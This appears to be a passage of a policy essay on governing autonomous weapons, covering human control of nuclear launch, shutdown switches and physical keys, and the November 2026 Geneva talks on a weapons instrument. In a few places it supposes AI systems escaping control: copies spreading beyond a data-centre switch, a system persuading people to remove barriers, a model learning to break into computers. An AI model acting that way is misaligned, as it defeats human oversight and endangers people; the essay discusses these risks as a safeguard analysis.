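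Human control of nuclear launch is the easiest of the four to agree on, because most nuclear powers lose little by promising it. The United States, Britain and France made that promise in 2022, two years before Biden and Xi made their joint statement. Human control prevents a machine from starting a nuclear war by itself, but leaders could still act on false information.

Reliable shutdown is the measure most directly aimed at a machine revolt, and it would also stop a runaway gun. But an army has reason to be wary of a remote switch that turns off all its drones, because an enemy hacker would look for that first. Timers and fuel limits avoid this risk, since they need no signal and nobody can trigger them early. A switch in a data centre is easier to protect, but it doesn't help if the people in charge trust the system and so don't use it, as in *AI 2027*, or if copies of the system have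 already spread elsewhere.

These measures do little to stop a ruler who controls the machines and intends to misuse them. Dividing control of the machines would help more, but that is a constitutional matter, which arms control talks rarely address.

The measures address both worries best when they put a physical barrier, such as a key, between software and a weapon. Such barriers protect against a fault, a hacker or a misaligned model without anyone having to identify the cause. They would fail if a system persuaded people to remove them.

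### The rules after Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide, among other things, whether to begin negotiating binding rules.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that early in the week a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. Russia and the United States gradually weakened the text. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three,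 the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, reports that a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks the result gives Russia and the United States a veto over any further step. The mandate permits a treaty, but any single government can block one because the states must agree by consensus.

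The Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. It also reminded governments that 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had supported a call for negotiations the month before.

Those states could write a treaty without the others. Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after consensus failed in the same forum. Russia, China and the United States joined neither treaty. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it might still make the weapons less acceptable and harder to buy, but it would not bind the armies best placed to build large swarms.

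In the meantime, national and EU rules leave considerable gaps. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Kritski and Almeida report that American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026, which is closer to the direct dialogue between major powers that Founders Pledge recommends.

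Neither Løvold's account of the conference nor A News's mentions a machine revolt. The people they quote talk about civilians, the laws of war and human control. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which has warned about extinction for years, criticised the outcome in much the same terms as the director of Stop Killer Robots, whose campaign is mainly about civilians. On this occasion, at least, both groups were asking for the same treaty.

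The Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons could help prevent a machine revolt, although it wasn't designed for that. An army would struggle to show that a weapon is predictable if it is controlled by a large general-purpose model whose aims no one can read. But the Geneva mandate covers only weapons, so it would not apply to a model that recommends targets at a headquarters, or to one in a company's data centre that has learned to break into other people's computers.
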